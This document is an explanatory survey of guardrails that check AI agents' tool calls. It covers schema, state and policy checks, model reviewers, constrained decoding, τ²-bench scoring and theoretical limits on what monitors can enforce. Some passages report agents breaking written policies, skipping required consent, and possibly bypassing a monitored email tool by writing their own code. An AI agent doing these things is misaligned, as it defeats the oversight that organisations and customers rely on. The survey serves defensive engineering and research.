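# Which errors software guardrails catch in agent tool use and which they miss

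## How an agent's tool calls are checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can take actions, such as changing a flight, looking up a patient's record, issuing a refund or querying a company database. Wrong actions can cost money and damage records, so developers add guardrails, which are ordinary code outside the model that inspects each action. A guardrail can accept, reject or change the proposed action or the result that comes back. It can catch only errors that are detectable from the information it receives. For example, it can detect a missing booking number from the request alone, but without access to the conversation it may not be able to tell that a cancellation is needless.

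### From a request to a tool call

The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. Another program, the harness, runs the model, finds the tool calls in its output, carries them out and adds the results to the text the model works from next. At each step, the model either calls a tool or replies to the user, and every tool output influences the steps after it (Hong, She and colleagues, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, 2026). A run is one attempt at a task, including all its messages, calls and results.

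Developers declare each tool to the model in advance. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, every tool has a unique name and comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it takes, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down. An airline's cancellation tool might have this declaration:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
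  "description": "Cancel a whole reservation and refund it",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reservation_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{6}$"}
    },
    "required": ["reservation_id"]
  }
}
```

A passenger asks the airline's agent to cancel a booking, and the model produces this call:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
  "arguments": {"reservation_id": "K7M2QX"}
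}
```

### Before the tool runs

The test that takes the least computation is a schema check, which compares the call with the tool's declaration. It checks that the required fields are present, that they have the right data type, and that their values fall within the allowed set or range. If the model left out the booking number, the arguments are empty and the call fails the check. Because a schema check uses only the arguments and the declaration, it doesn't need access to the airline's records and always gives the same result for the same inputs.

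The booking number K7M2QX passes a format check even if no one ever made a booking under it. A state check looks up the number in the current records and rejects the call if there is no match. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) similarly distinguishes "interface validity", whether a call matches its declared form, from "execution validity", whether the system can carry it out in its current state. Live booking services make the same distinction. In *Cancel Booking*, an error list from the travel-technology company Sabre, a request with no cancellation data produces a BAD_REQUEST error, while a request for a flight segment that does not exist produces INVALID_DATA. Another type, REQUEST_NOT_ALLOWED, covers clear requests that the service refuses, such as cancelling only part of certain bookings.

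Now suppose the booking exists, but the passenger has already flown the first leg, so the airline's rules forbid cancellation. The database may not prevent it, and the tool could still mark the booking as cancelled and send the refund. A policy check is code that tests a valid call against the organisation's rules. Here it would read the booking, the flight records and the current time. It can also check who is asking. Hong and colleagues give the example of checking that the ticket belongs to the user in the conversation before any cancellation. They judged that code could enforce 74% of the rules they analysed.

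Whoever builds the tool decides whether such a rule exists in code. Booking.com's developer page *Error handling* lists completed car rentals among the reservations that its service will not cancel, so an agent that tries to cancel one will get an error. In an airline test that Hong and colleagues examined, the equivalent rule was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken.

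Rules that depend on the conversation are harder to code. Suppose the airline refunds insured passengers who cancel because of illness. Its records show whether a passenger is insured, but not why they cancelled. A policy check can use the reason only if the tool has a field for it. The agent fills in that field, so the code checks the agent's account of what the passenger wrote.

A model reviewer is a language model that judges a proposed call. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes one from IBM called SPARC, which takes in the message history, the tool declarations and the call. SPARC first uses fixed rules to catch malformed calls. One or more language models then judge whether the agent picked a suitable tool, whether the argument values have a basis in the conversation, and whether the agent skipped a step that should come first. If a passenger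 asked to cancel Tuesday's flight and the agent is about to cancel Thursday's, this may be the first layer with enough information to detect the error. SPARC returns the type of problem, the evidence and a suggested correction.

A model reviewer can approve a bad call or reject one it should have allowed, which is called a false block. Coded checks also produce false blocks when the rule in the code is stricter than the real one. Hong and colleagues object mainly to the bad approvals. They argue that model-based guardrails make forbidden actions rarer but cannot rule any of them out, whereas a coded check can rule out violations of the rules it covers.

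Human approval usually comes last, because it is slow. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools that checks every call against a schema, checks whether the agent's role may use the tool and whether the agent may act on that particular record, and rates the call's risk. Above a set level of risk, the system pauses the call, saves its parameters and asks a person to approve it. Each tool has a starting risk level, which goes up one level if the action can't be undone and down one if it affects a single record. The irreversible cancellation of one booking therefore stays at the tool's starting level, and that level determines whether a person reviews it. The errors an approver can catch depend on what the request displays, and a person who sees only the booking number has less information about the case than a model reviewer with the whole conversation.

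### What a rejection sends back

When a guardrail rejects a call, the agent usually tries again, so it matters whether the model receives an explanation, a bare error code, or nothing. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal to amend the Model Context Protocol, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. In August 2025, a model submits a date in December 2024. The server returns the code -32602 and the words "Invalid params", which the program running the model may not pass on. According to fredericbarthelet, the coding assistant Cursor typically repeated such a request three times. If the reply instead explained that dates must be in the future and gave today's date, the model could correct the year.

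The Model Context Protocol's developer guide, *Errors*, now describes two separate paths for errors. A tool error goes back to the model as an ordinary result with an error flag, so the model can read it and recover. A protocol error never reaches the model. For the agent, this amounts to a silent block, since the call had no effect and no text explains why.

### After the tool has run

None of these layers can catch a tool that accepts a correct call and then fails to do the job. Wix's *Cancel Ticket Reservation* describes an event-ticket service that cancels only pending reservations. If a program tries to cancel a confirmed one, the service returns the reservation unchanged, and Wix advises developers to check the returned status. An agent that takes the reply for success will wrongly tell the customer that the booking is cancelled.

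Wright and colleagues describe a similar problem with services that return "200 OK", the standard web code for success, with a message such as "Service under maintenance". Their toolkit gives the user's question and the tool's response to a language model, which grades the request as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished. Pan and Hou have the tool read the affected record again after a change and compare it with what the agent set out to do. This is a strong test for a cancellation, because the booking's status shows whether it went through. A fare search that returns the wrong prices is harder to check, because there may be no second record to compare them with.

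### Five kinds of error

| Error | Meaning | Airline example | First layer that could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The call breaks the tool's declared form | The booking number is missing | Schema check |
| Invalid record | The call refers to data that does not exist, or tries to write data that breaks a database rule | No booking has the number K7M2QX | State check |
| Policy breach | The software can carry out the action, but the organisation's rules forbid it | The agent cancels a trip after the passenger has flown the first leg | Policy check |
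| Poor decision | The action is permitted but serves the goal worse than another available one | A passenger wants to leave a day later; the agent cancels and rebooks at a higher price when a flight change would have cost less | Model reviewer |
| Silent failure | The call appears to succeed but does not do or answer what the agent asked | The tool reports no error, but the booking is still confirmed | Check of the result |

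The last column assumes that somebody has built the layer. If nobody has coded the rule about flown flights, the policy breach passes to the model reviewer, or the customer receives the money. How an error is classed also depends on the organisation's written rules. If an airline required agents to offer a flight change before cancelling, the poor decision in the table would become a policy breach that code might catch. Sigdel and Baral use a broader term, "semantic misuse", for any well-formed call that does not suit the task.

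The same mistake can fall into several of these classes. Suppose the model gets one character of the booking number wrong. If it drops the character, the schema check rejects the call. If it substitutes another, the new number probably matches no booking, and the state check rejects the call. If the new number belongs to another customer, only a policy check on ownership will catch the mistake. If it belongs to a different trip by the same passenger, the call is well-formed, the booking exists, the owner matches and the cancellation may well be within the rules.

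### Constrained decoding

Developers can also prevent malformed calls at the source. A language model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick. The software works out from the schema which tokens could still lead to a valid call, given the text so far, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the remainder. If x is the text so far and A(x) is the set of tokens still allowed, the new probability of a token t in A(x) is

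p′(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ p(u | x), summing over every u in A(x).

If the software implements this correctly, any call the model finishes will match the parts of the schema that the software supports. A length limit can still cut a call off partway.

The guarantee covers only the form of a value. The pattern in the declaration above allows about 2.2 billion booking numbers, and an airline with 2,000 bookings on file would recognise roughly one in a million of them. In the flight-booking example from fredericbarthelet, the schema can require a date to have two digits, two digits and four digits separated by slashes, but that pattern would also accept 45/19/2024. Some conditions cannot be expressed in a schema at all. For example, the schema cannot require a date in the future, because that depends on today's date.

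Constrained decoding can make an error harder to catch. Suppose the passenger never gave a booking number, but the software forces the model to produce a cancellation call. The model cannot omit the field, so it fills in six made-up characters. A schema check would have caught the missing field, but catching the invented number requires a state check, and even that would miss the error if the number happened to match a real booking. Developers can reduce this risk by always letting the model ask the passenger a question instead of making a call.

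### τ²-bench

Many studies of guardrails rely on one customer-service test, τ²-bench (read "tau-squared bench"). *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a mobile-phone company to an earlier test, τ-bench, which covered an airline and an online shop. A second language model plays the customer from a written scenario, while the agent under test talks to it and calls tools. The airline has 50 tasks, 12 tools and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The shop has 115 tasks and 13 tools. The phone company has 114 tasks in its standard set. There the simulated customer has tools too, 30 of them, for actions such as switching off airplane mode or reseating a SIM card, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair.

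The agent's prompt contains the company's rules as a written policy. At the airline, a passenger may cancel within 24 hours of booking, if the airline has cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if insurance covers the reason. Once the passenger has flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human. The agent has to check these conditions itself because the tools do not enforce them. The airline's policy includes the warning that "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met" and a similar one about flight changes. The phone company's policy has one about payment requests for bills that are not overdue.

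So τ²-bench is a good test of whether a model follows written rules unaided. But an added guardrail has more errors to catch there than in a live service that already refuses some of these requests itself, as Booking.com's does. A large gain from a guardrail on τ²-bench may therefore not carry over to a company with stricter tools.

Scoring depends mainly on the outcome. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline or shop run passes only if the final database is correct and the agent has told the customer the information the task requires. For the phone company, test functions check the final state, such as whether the phone has service. An agent that sent three malformed calls before the correct one can still get full marks. An agent can also get full marks despite a skipped check, which means it omitted a verification the policy requires but the outcome was still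 correct. For example, the airline's policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before a change, but an agent that never asked can pass if the booking is correct. When the correct response is to refuse, an agent that changes nothing passes the database test whether or not it looked anything up.

Models vary from one run to the next, so Barres and colleagues ran every task four times. With four runs per task, pass^1 is the average share of runs that succeed, and pass^4 is the share of tasks on which all four runs succeed. In general, pass^k is the average over tasks of the chance that k runs picked at random from a task's n runs were all successes. If c of the n runs succeed, that chance is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A task with three successes out of four adds 0.75 to the pass^1 average and nothing to pass^4. The two measures can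 differ widely. Wright and colleagues tested the older model GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks and recorded a pass^1 of 0.47 and a pass^4 of 0.26 before they added their reviewer.

Small differences in these scores deserve some suspicion. Barres and colleagues had people read sample conversations and found that the simulated customer had made the task impossible in 13 of 100 airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of phone company conversations. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a university leaderboard, lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions with the policy. Barres and colleagues revised task descriptions for the newer version, but it still has only 50 airline tasks. Each is worth two percentage points of pass^4, so two tasks can account for a four-point improvement.

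## What a check can decide in theory

A check, whether it is a line of code or a model reviewer, works as a function. It takes in information about a proposed call and returns a verdict:

g(a, s, h) = accept or reject

Here a is the call, s is the current state of the organisation's records, and h is the history of the run so far, including the conversation. A schema check uses only a, and a state check uses a and s. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose a more general function that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the earlier steps.

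A check returns the same verdict for any two situations that give it the same inputs. This creates several limits that better code or a better model can't remove.

### Missing information

Suppose an airline's agent must get an explicit yes before it books a flight. In one conversation, the agent sends the booking call after the customer agrees. In another, it sends the same call while the customer is still asking about baggage. A check that receives only the call must be wrong in one of the two cases.

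Let p be the probability that the correct verdict is "reject", given everything the check receives. Accepting is wrong with probability p and rejecting is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the lowest possible error rate is

min(p, 1 − p).

If 30% of booking calls come without a yes from the user, p is 0.3. A check that accepts every call is wrong 30% of the time, and one that rejects every call is wrong 70% of the time. Rejecting a random share q of the calls doesn't help, because the error rate is then 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest when q is zero.

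More information lowers this floor. Suppose half the calls come from a web page with a confirmation button, where 2% lack the customer's agreement, and half come from a chat window, where 58% do, so the overall share without agreement is still 30%. A check that also receives the channel can accept the web calls and reject the chat calls, for an error rate of (2% + 42%) / 2 = 22%. If the whole conversation always shows whether the customer agreed, a check that receives it has a floor of zero, though a model that misreads the conversation will still make errors.

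The verdict with the fewest errors may not be the cheapest. If a wrong booking costs $200 to undo and an employee's review costs $10, accepting everything costs an average of 0.3 × $200 = $60 per call. The airline would save money by having an employee review every booking, even though 70% of the reviews would find nothing wrong.

In an appendix to *POLICYGUARD* (2026), Kang, Yu and Hwang prove a similar limit for checks that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Let c be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given both the call and its history. For a check that receives only the call, the lowest average squared error is

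E[c(1 − c)] + E[Var(c | a)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the error added by leaving the history out, measured by how much c varies between histories that lead to the same call. In the original booking example, the history fully determines the answer, so c is 1 for 70% of calls and 0 for the rest, and the first term is zero. The best score the check can give is 0.7, with an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, all of it from the missing history. This limit matters for much of the τ²-bench airline policy, where Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

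*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that for any given rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule or combination of models using the same information can beat. It also shows how to set a check's threshold from past violations so that the check misses no more than a chosen share of new ones. When the information is poor, the only threshold that meets this target may be one that blocks every call.

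In the booking example, only the agent has access to the conversation. A check can also have information that the agent lacks. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount plan that only human resources staff and managers may read. Neither the file's name nor the tool's output shows this restriction, so the agent shares the file.

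Wu and Gong call an action a policy-invisible violation if it meets four conditions:

- The user explicitly asked for it.
- The call is well-formed and suits the conversation.
- The tool responses contain no information about the policy.
- The action breaks a rule that depends on the organisation's records.

Wu and Gong's eight categories include writing to a lawyer whose engagement has ended and deleting an email thread tied to a live legal case. They gave five models 60 risky requests each, and each model committed violations on 54 to 59 of them. The instructions told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised those numbers. Adding general company rules to the instructions cut the share of risky requests that ended in a violation from 95% to 41%, although the models still had no way to look up which files were restricted. Some of the original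 violations therefore came from a lack of caution as well as a lack of facts.

### Single steps and whole sequences

A company limits each refund to $250 and each customer's refunds to $500 a month. Its agent gives one customer three refunds of $200 in one month. Each refund is within the $250 limit, but the $600 total exceeds the monthly limit. A check can reject the third refund only if it counts the $400 the agent has already refunded. Kaptein and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve a total, in which an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Either step may be harmless alone, but together they can leak data.

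*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for runs in which every step passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks the policy. It distinguishes four types of violation, each with its own repair.

| Type | How it happens | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Several steps change the count that decides who must handle a case | An insurance application has four exceptions and needs review at three; earlier steps clear three of them, so it skips review | Recount from the original evidence |
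| Threshold laundering | A value passes its check, and a later step pushes it over the limit | Past losses of $210,000 pass a $250,000 limit; a later document adds $75,000 | Repeat the check on the final value |
| Cumulative sum | Permitted actions add up to more than a limit that no step tests | Three $90 purchases each pass a $100 limit but exceed a daily limit of $250 | Add a check on the total |
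| Context collapse | Each summary leaves out a little, until the file supports a different decision | An underwriter approves an application from a file that contains one of five important facts | Decide again from the original submission |

The refund example involves a cumulative sum, so a check can catch the error before the third refund if it has access to the earlier ones. Threshold laundering needs a different fix because the $75,000 claim has not arrived when the check runs. Past records would not help at that point, so the check has to run again before the insurer commits to a quote.

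Kurady and colleagues illustrate the types with invented cases and don't measure how often each type occurs. Their example of authority creep is less clear than the others. One step clears an exception by correcting an address, another by removing a duplicate claim, and a third by judging a discrepancy too small to matter. Their definition of authority creep excludes correcting errors, so if the first two steps were genuine corrections, the application had only two real exceptions and never needed review. A recount therefore has to separate corrections from judgement calls, and Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that a language model doing the recount may repeat the original model's judgement.

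### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Even a check with a complete record of the run so far cannot enforce some rules, because whether the run breaks them depends on what happens next. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs at a definite point in the run and nothing afterwards can undo it.

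"Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and then halts the program if it tries to send a message. "Every customer who pays receives the service" is not a safety property, because the seller could always still deliver at the next step. A monitor can block the seller's other actions after payment, but it can't force delivery if the seller does nothing.

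A monitor also cannot exactly enforce a rule that compares different runs. For example, whether a message gives away a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, but a monitor has only the actual run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all messages once the program has read the secret. Schneider points out that a stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs and, in the extreme case, all runs.

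Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can also hold back a program's actions or insert new ones. It requires that everything the monitor lets out obey the rule (soundness) and that a run that already obeys the rule keep its meaning (transparency). In one example, a buyer must pay for any apples taken. The monitor holds back the action of taking apples until the payment arrives, then releases both actions together.

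For runs that end, this method can enforce any rule that a computer can test on a single run. The monitor holds back all actions until the sequence obeys the rule, then releases them. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to runs that may never end. For these runs, edit automata can enforce every reasonable rule that a valid endless run satisfies again and again along the way, including some that are not safety properties.

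A guardrail can rarely hold back an agent's actions until it has seen later ones, because the agent usually needs the result of one call before it can write the next. Ligatti and colleagues noted in 2003 that interactive programs generally need a monitor that lets each valid action through before it checks the next. If such a program may attempt its actions in any order, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties.

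Ray proves a similar result for checks on irreversible tool calls, using the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the check accepts the payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation comes, and if it rejects the payment, it also blocks the runs in which the confirmation would have come. Letting the check replace the payment with another action doesn't make any more rules enforceable. A check can enforce spending caps by keeping a running total for each recipient and rejecting any payment that would exceed the cap. Ray's result assumes that the check receives correct facts, but a fallible model may supply some of them, such as whether an email contains personal data.

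### Permission and quality

Even a perfect permission check doesn't measure how good a permitted action is. Suppose the passenger in the earlier example, who wants to leave a day later, can change the flight for $115 or cancel and buy a new ticket for a net $200. The airline's rules allow both, so the check accepts both.

In decision theory, the regret of an action is how much worse it is than the best available option. For an agent choosing among permitted actions,

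regret(a) = C(a) − min C(b),

where C is the expected cost, given what the agent could know at the time, and the minimum is over every permitted action b. The flight change has a regret of zero and the new ticket has a regret of $85. An agent that always picked the most expensive permitted option would pass every check.

Regret also measures the loss from false blocks. If a check wrongly rejects the flight change, the best remaining option costs the passenger $85 more. Ray's measure of lost usefulness covers only how often a check interferes with compliant actions, so a check that never interferes with them scores perfectly, however poor the agent's choices are.

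A developer could add a rule that rejects any option costing over $20 more than the cheapest one. The check would then need the price of every alternative, which the airline's systems could supply. It would also need the passenger's preferences. Suppose the changed flight lands in the evening, the new ticket gets the passenger there by morning, and arriving by noon is worth $100 to them. Counting that $100, the flight change costs $215 and the new ticket $200. The new ticket is the better choice, but the $20 rule would reject it. The passenger may have mentioned the noon deadline in the conversation, but the price list doesn't contain it.

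Automatic corrections have the same limit. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail with a companion program that searches for a permitted version of a rejected call. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the program can reduce the amount to 40. But 10 would also fit the budget, and the budget rule gives no reason to prefer either amount. The developers have to specify separately which changes preserve the user's intent.

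### Proofs and written policies

Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their guardrail accepts a call only if at least one permission covers it, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation produces no errors. They proved that whenever the guardrail accepts a call, the call and its history satisfy the formal version of these conditions. If the guardrail receives accurate information and every call with consequences passes through it, the agent can't carry out an action that the formal rules forbid.

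The proof doesn't establish that the formal rules match the written policy. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft the rules and then corrected them by hand, and they state that "errors or omissions in this step are not caught by the proofs". Two of their rules are stricter than the policy they came from. The proof also doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent. In their experiments a language model created that record, sometimes incorrectly. The guardrail could then accept a call the customer had not agreed to, and the theorem would still hold.

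A small mistake in translating a policy into code can make a check enforce the wrong rule. For example, if an airline lets passengers cancel within 24 hours of booking, a programmer might write a check that accepts cancellations until the end of the next calendar day. The check would then accept a cancellation at 8 p.m. on Tuesday for a booking made at 9 a.m. on Monday, 35 hours earlier. A proof that the code applies the calendar-day rule correctly to every possible booking would not reveal the mistake.

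Omissions are harder to notice. Schneider pointed out that a ban on sending messages works only if the formal definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one. Similarly, Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent that can write code might write its own email function and bypass the email tool that the company monitors. Schneider recommended working out the consequences of the formal rule and trying it on specific cases, which would expose the 35-hour cancellation if someone thought to test that case.

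Kang and colleagues avoid the translation by giving a language model the original policy text and the conversation each time it judges a call, but the model can still misread either one.

### Bringing more errors within reach

Developers can relax some of these limits by giving a check more information. Wu and Gong built a guardrail called Sentinel that holds a map of the organisation's people, documents and projects, with details such as who may read each file. Sentinel applies each proposed action to a temporary copy of the map and tests whether the result breaks any of seven conditions. It also tracks what the agent has read, so it can let the agent read an internal financial report but block a later attempt to email a summary to an outside partner.

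Wu and Gong applied Sentinel to recordings of their test runs. It blocked 267 of the 304 runs that contained violations, while a simple filter that searched the visible text for signs of sensitive content blocked 122. Each also blocked five safe runs. This is close to a best case, because Wu and Gong wrote the test cases, the records and the conditions themselves. Even so, 24 of the 37 misses came from situations the conditions did not fully cover. Recordings also can't show what an agent would do after a block. Ray proves that once blocking changes an agent's later proposals, data from unguarded runs may not be enough to work out how the guardrail would perform in use.

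A record of the run helps a check enforce rules about the order of calls. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds each proposed call to the list of earlier calls and checks whether the extended list still follows the rules. LeanGuard can test whether a condition held at the previous relevant event, at any earlier time, or continuously since some event, so it can require an agent to look up a booking before cancelling it. Enforcing a monthly refund cap requires a record that covers other runs too, since earlier refunds may have happened in them.

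Shared records create a timing problem when several agents work at once. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of two agents transferring money from different accounts that belong to the same team. Suppose the team has a $500 limit and has spent nothing. Each agent proposes a $300 transfer, both checks read a total of zero, and both transfers go through. To prevent this, the system has to set aside the first $300 before it checks the second transfer. LeanGuard similarly records an accepted call before the tool runs.

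Rewording a rule can also make it enforceable. Schneider considered a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can halt the program before it reaches the limit. The new rule is weaker, however, because a user may still be waiting after the program has halted.

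The airline's consent rule can change in the same way. The booking tool can require a single-use confirmation from a button that shows the exact flight and price, which code can check without interpreting the conversation. The drawback is that the tool will wrongly block a customer who types "yes, go ahead" but never presses the button. For the payment rule, the developer can have the payment tool send the confirmation itself, so that the agent has no separate step to omit.

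These repairs all require complete, correctly matched records. Kurady and colleagues warn that if an early step deletes evidence instead of marking it as resolved, no later check can recover it. A check on total refunds can also fail when one customer has two accounts. If one account has $400 of refunds and the other has $200, the customer has received $600, but neither account has reached the $500 cap.

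## Rule counts and how much of a written policy code can enforce

A few research groups have classified the rules in written policies one by one to see how many code can enforce. For the τ²-bench airline policy, Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 rules. Kang and colleagues judged that 29 of 43 rules are beyond any check that reads only a call's arguments. Both can be right because the two groups gave the check different information and split the policy into rules differently.

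### Agent tests without checkable rules

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University first asked what rules existing agent safety tests contain. They searched preprints posted between January 2022 and March 2026 for benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and narrowed 553 candidate papers to 80 benchmarks that test whether tool-calling agents behave safely or securely. They then sorted the 80 by the rules each gives the agent.

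| Rules given to the agent | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 61% |
| Goals with undefined terms | 19 | 24% |
| Verifiable rules for all tasks | 5 | 6% |
| Verifiable rules for a single task | 2 | 3% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

The top two rows are the 85% of benchmarks that Hong and colleagues describe as having no verifiable requirements. In one of these, AgentHarm, an agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, but no instruction requires it to put safety above the user's request. Another has the rule "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" but doesn't define "unsafe". A programmer can't write a check for either expectation, but can write one for the τ²-bench airline's rule about partly flown trips.

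Unstated rules can also contradict each other without anyone noticing. In CRMArena-Pro, a test of sales and customer-service agents, the agent must refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified in one task, because answering would violate privacy, but must answer almost the same question in another. Hong and colleagues planned to infer the missing policies from how such benchmarks score agents, but gave up because conflicts like this were common.

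All five benchmarks that have verifiable rules for every task test agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. Hong and colleagues argue that these are the agents whose rules a company can list in advance, but 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents had no such list. These figures describe research benchmarks, and a company's own manual may be much more precise.

### Sorting the rules of three policies

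Four of the five benchmarks with verifiable rules cover customer service. Hong and colleagues chose τ²-bench, the most widely used of the four, and CAR-bench, the one benchmark that covers something else.

CAR-bench tests an in-car voice assistant that controls features such as windows, climate and navigation. The benchmark has 58 tools, 19 policies and 254 public tasks, according to *Policy as Code* (2026). *TRACE* (2026) describes its three types of task. Base tasks are ordinary requests. In hallucination tasks, the testers have removed a tool, parameter or result that the agent needs, and the agent must admit that it can't do the job. Disambiguation tasks contain an unclear request, which the agent should resolve by itself if possible and otherwise ask about. To pass, an agent must reach the right final state, make the right tool calls, follow the policy and end the conversation correctly,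 according to *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026). One rule requires the agent to list the details of an action and get the driver's explicit agreement before calling any tool whose description begins with REQUIRES_CONFIRMATION.

For a third field, Hong and colleagues used MedAgentBench, which has 300 tasks in an electronic medical record system, such as looking up a patient's data or ordering medication. It has no safety policy, so they had language models generate one. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools, without being told that anyone would try to enforce them. An automated hazard analysis, which works out how a system could cause harm and derives rules to prevent it, then produced 5,138 candidate rules. Sampling, merging and splitting reduced these to 38, for a total of 88 rules. No medical expert reviewed them.

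Hong and colleagues treated each sentence of the τ²-bench and CAR-bench policies as a possible rule. They set aside sentences that only give information and rules that the agent's behaviour couldn't satisfy, such as a ban on storing personal data permanently. For each remaining rule, they asked whether any of six kinds of coded guardrail could enforce it. Their examples come from an imaginary airline agent.

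| Guardrail | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before a cancellation, check that the ticket belongs to the user |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
| Temporal logic | Block every other tool until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have code, not the model, ask the user to confirm a cancellation |
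| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of text from the model |

In the paper, "API validation" means checks that run when the agent calls a tool, including both state checks and policy checks. These checks account for most of the effect in its results.

| Policy | Candidate rules | In scope | Enforceable | By API validation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline) | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) | 34 |
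| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) | 11 |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) | 16 |
| All three | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 |

Adding schema constraints, confirmation steps and response templates raises the number of rules covered from 61 to 88, or 95% of the enforceable rules. Only five rules, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow tracking. This is useful for developers to know, because much of the research on coded guardrails concerns those two more demanding methods.

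The medical policy, which supplies 57 of the 126 rules, lowers the overall figure to 74%. In the two policies that people wrote, code can enforce 59 of 69 rules, or 86%. Some rules counted as enforceable also require specialist knowledge to code. Hong and colleagues didn't code ten of the medical policy's 34 enforceable rules because the code would need facts such as the correct dosage units for each drug.

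They grouped the rules that code couldn't enforce into four kinds:

- Persona and style: a medical assistant must stay neutral.
- No made-up information: the airline agent may pass on only what the user or the tools have provided.
- Procedure: when booking a flight, the agent must ask for the user's details before the trip details.
- Common sense: the agent must not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it.

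Most of these rules concern what the agent writes to the user, which a check on tool calls doesn't receive. To enforce the compensation rule in code, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user replies with exactly the word "compensation". This would keep the tools blocked for a customer who writes "I want something for the six hours I spent at the gate". For the booking procedure, they suggest using two agents, one for each stage, which means rebuilding the system.

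### Two counts of the same airline policy

Kang and colleagues extracted 43 requirements by hand from the 167-line airline policy. They called a requirement argument-level if it can be tested using only the arguments of the call that changes a record and fixed calculations, and process-level if the test also needs the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup.

| Part of the policy | Argument-level | Process-level |
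|---|---|---|
| Rules for every action | 0 | 5 |
| Booking | 7 | 6 |
| Changing a booking | 6 | 7 |
| Cancelling | 0 | 5 |
| Refunds and compensation | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 29 |

The 29 process-level requirements are 67% of the total. Kang and colleagues considered three of them borderline, and reclassifying those three lowers the share to 60%.

Their labels for individual rules explain much of the gap between the two studies. Of the 29 requirements that are not argument-level, 15 need only the conversation, ten need only a database lookup, and four need both. Code with access to the airline's database can do the lookups itself, as does ToolGuard, a coded guardrail that Kang and colleagues compared with their own. With those ten added to the 14 argument-level requirements, code could enforce up to 24 of the 43, or 56%. The remaining gap between 56% and 82% comes from changes to the tools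 and from how each group divided up the policy.

Kang and colleagues label the ban on cancelling partly flown trips process-level because checking it requires looking up the flight's status. Hong and colleagues give the same ban as an example of a basic rule that the tool itself should enforce. The two groups agree on which facts the check needs and differ only on whether the check may look them up.

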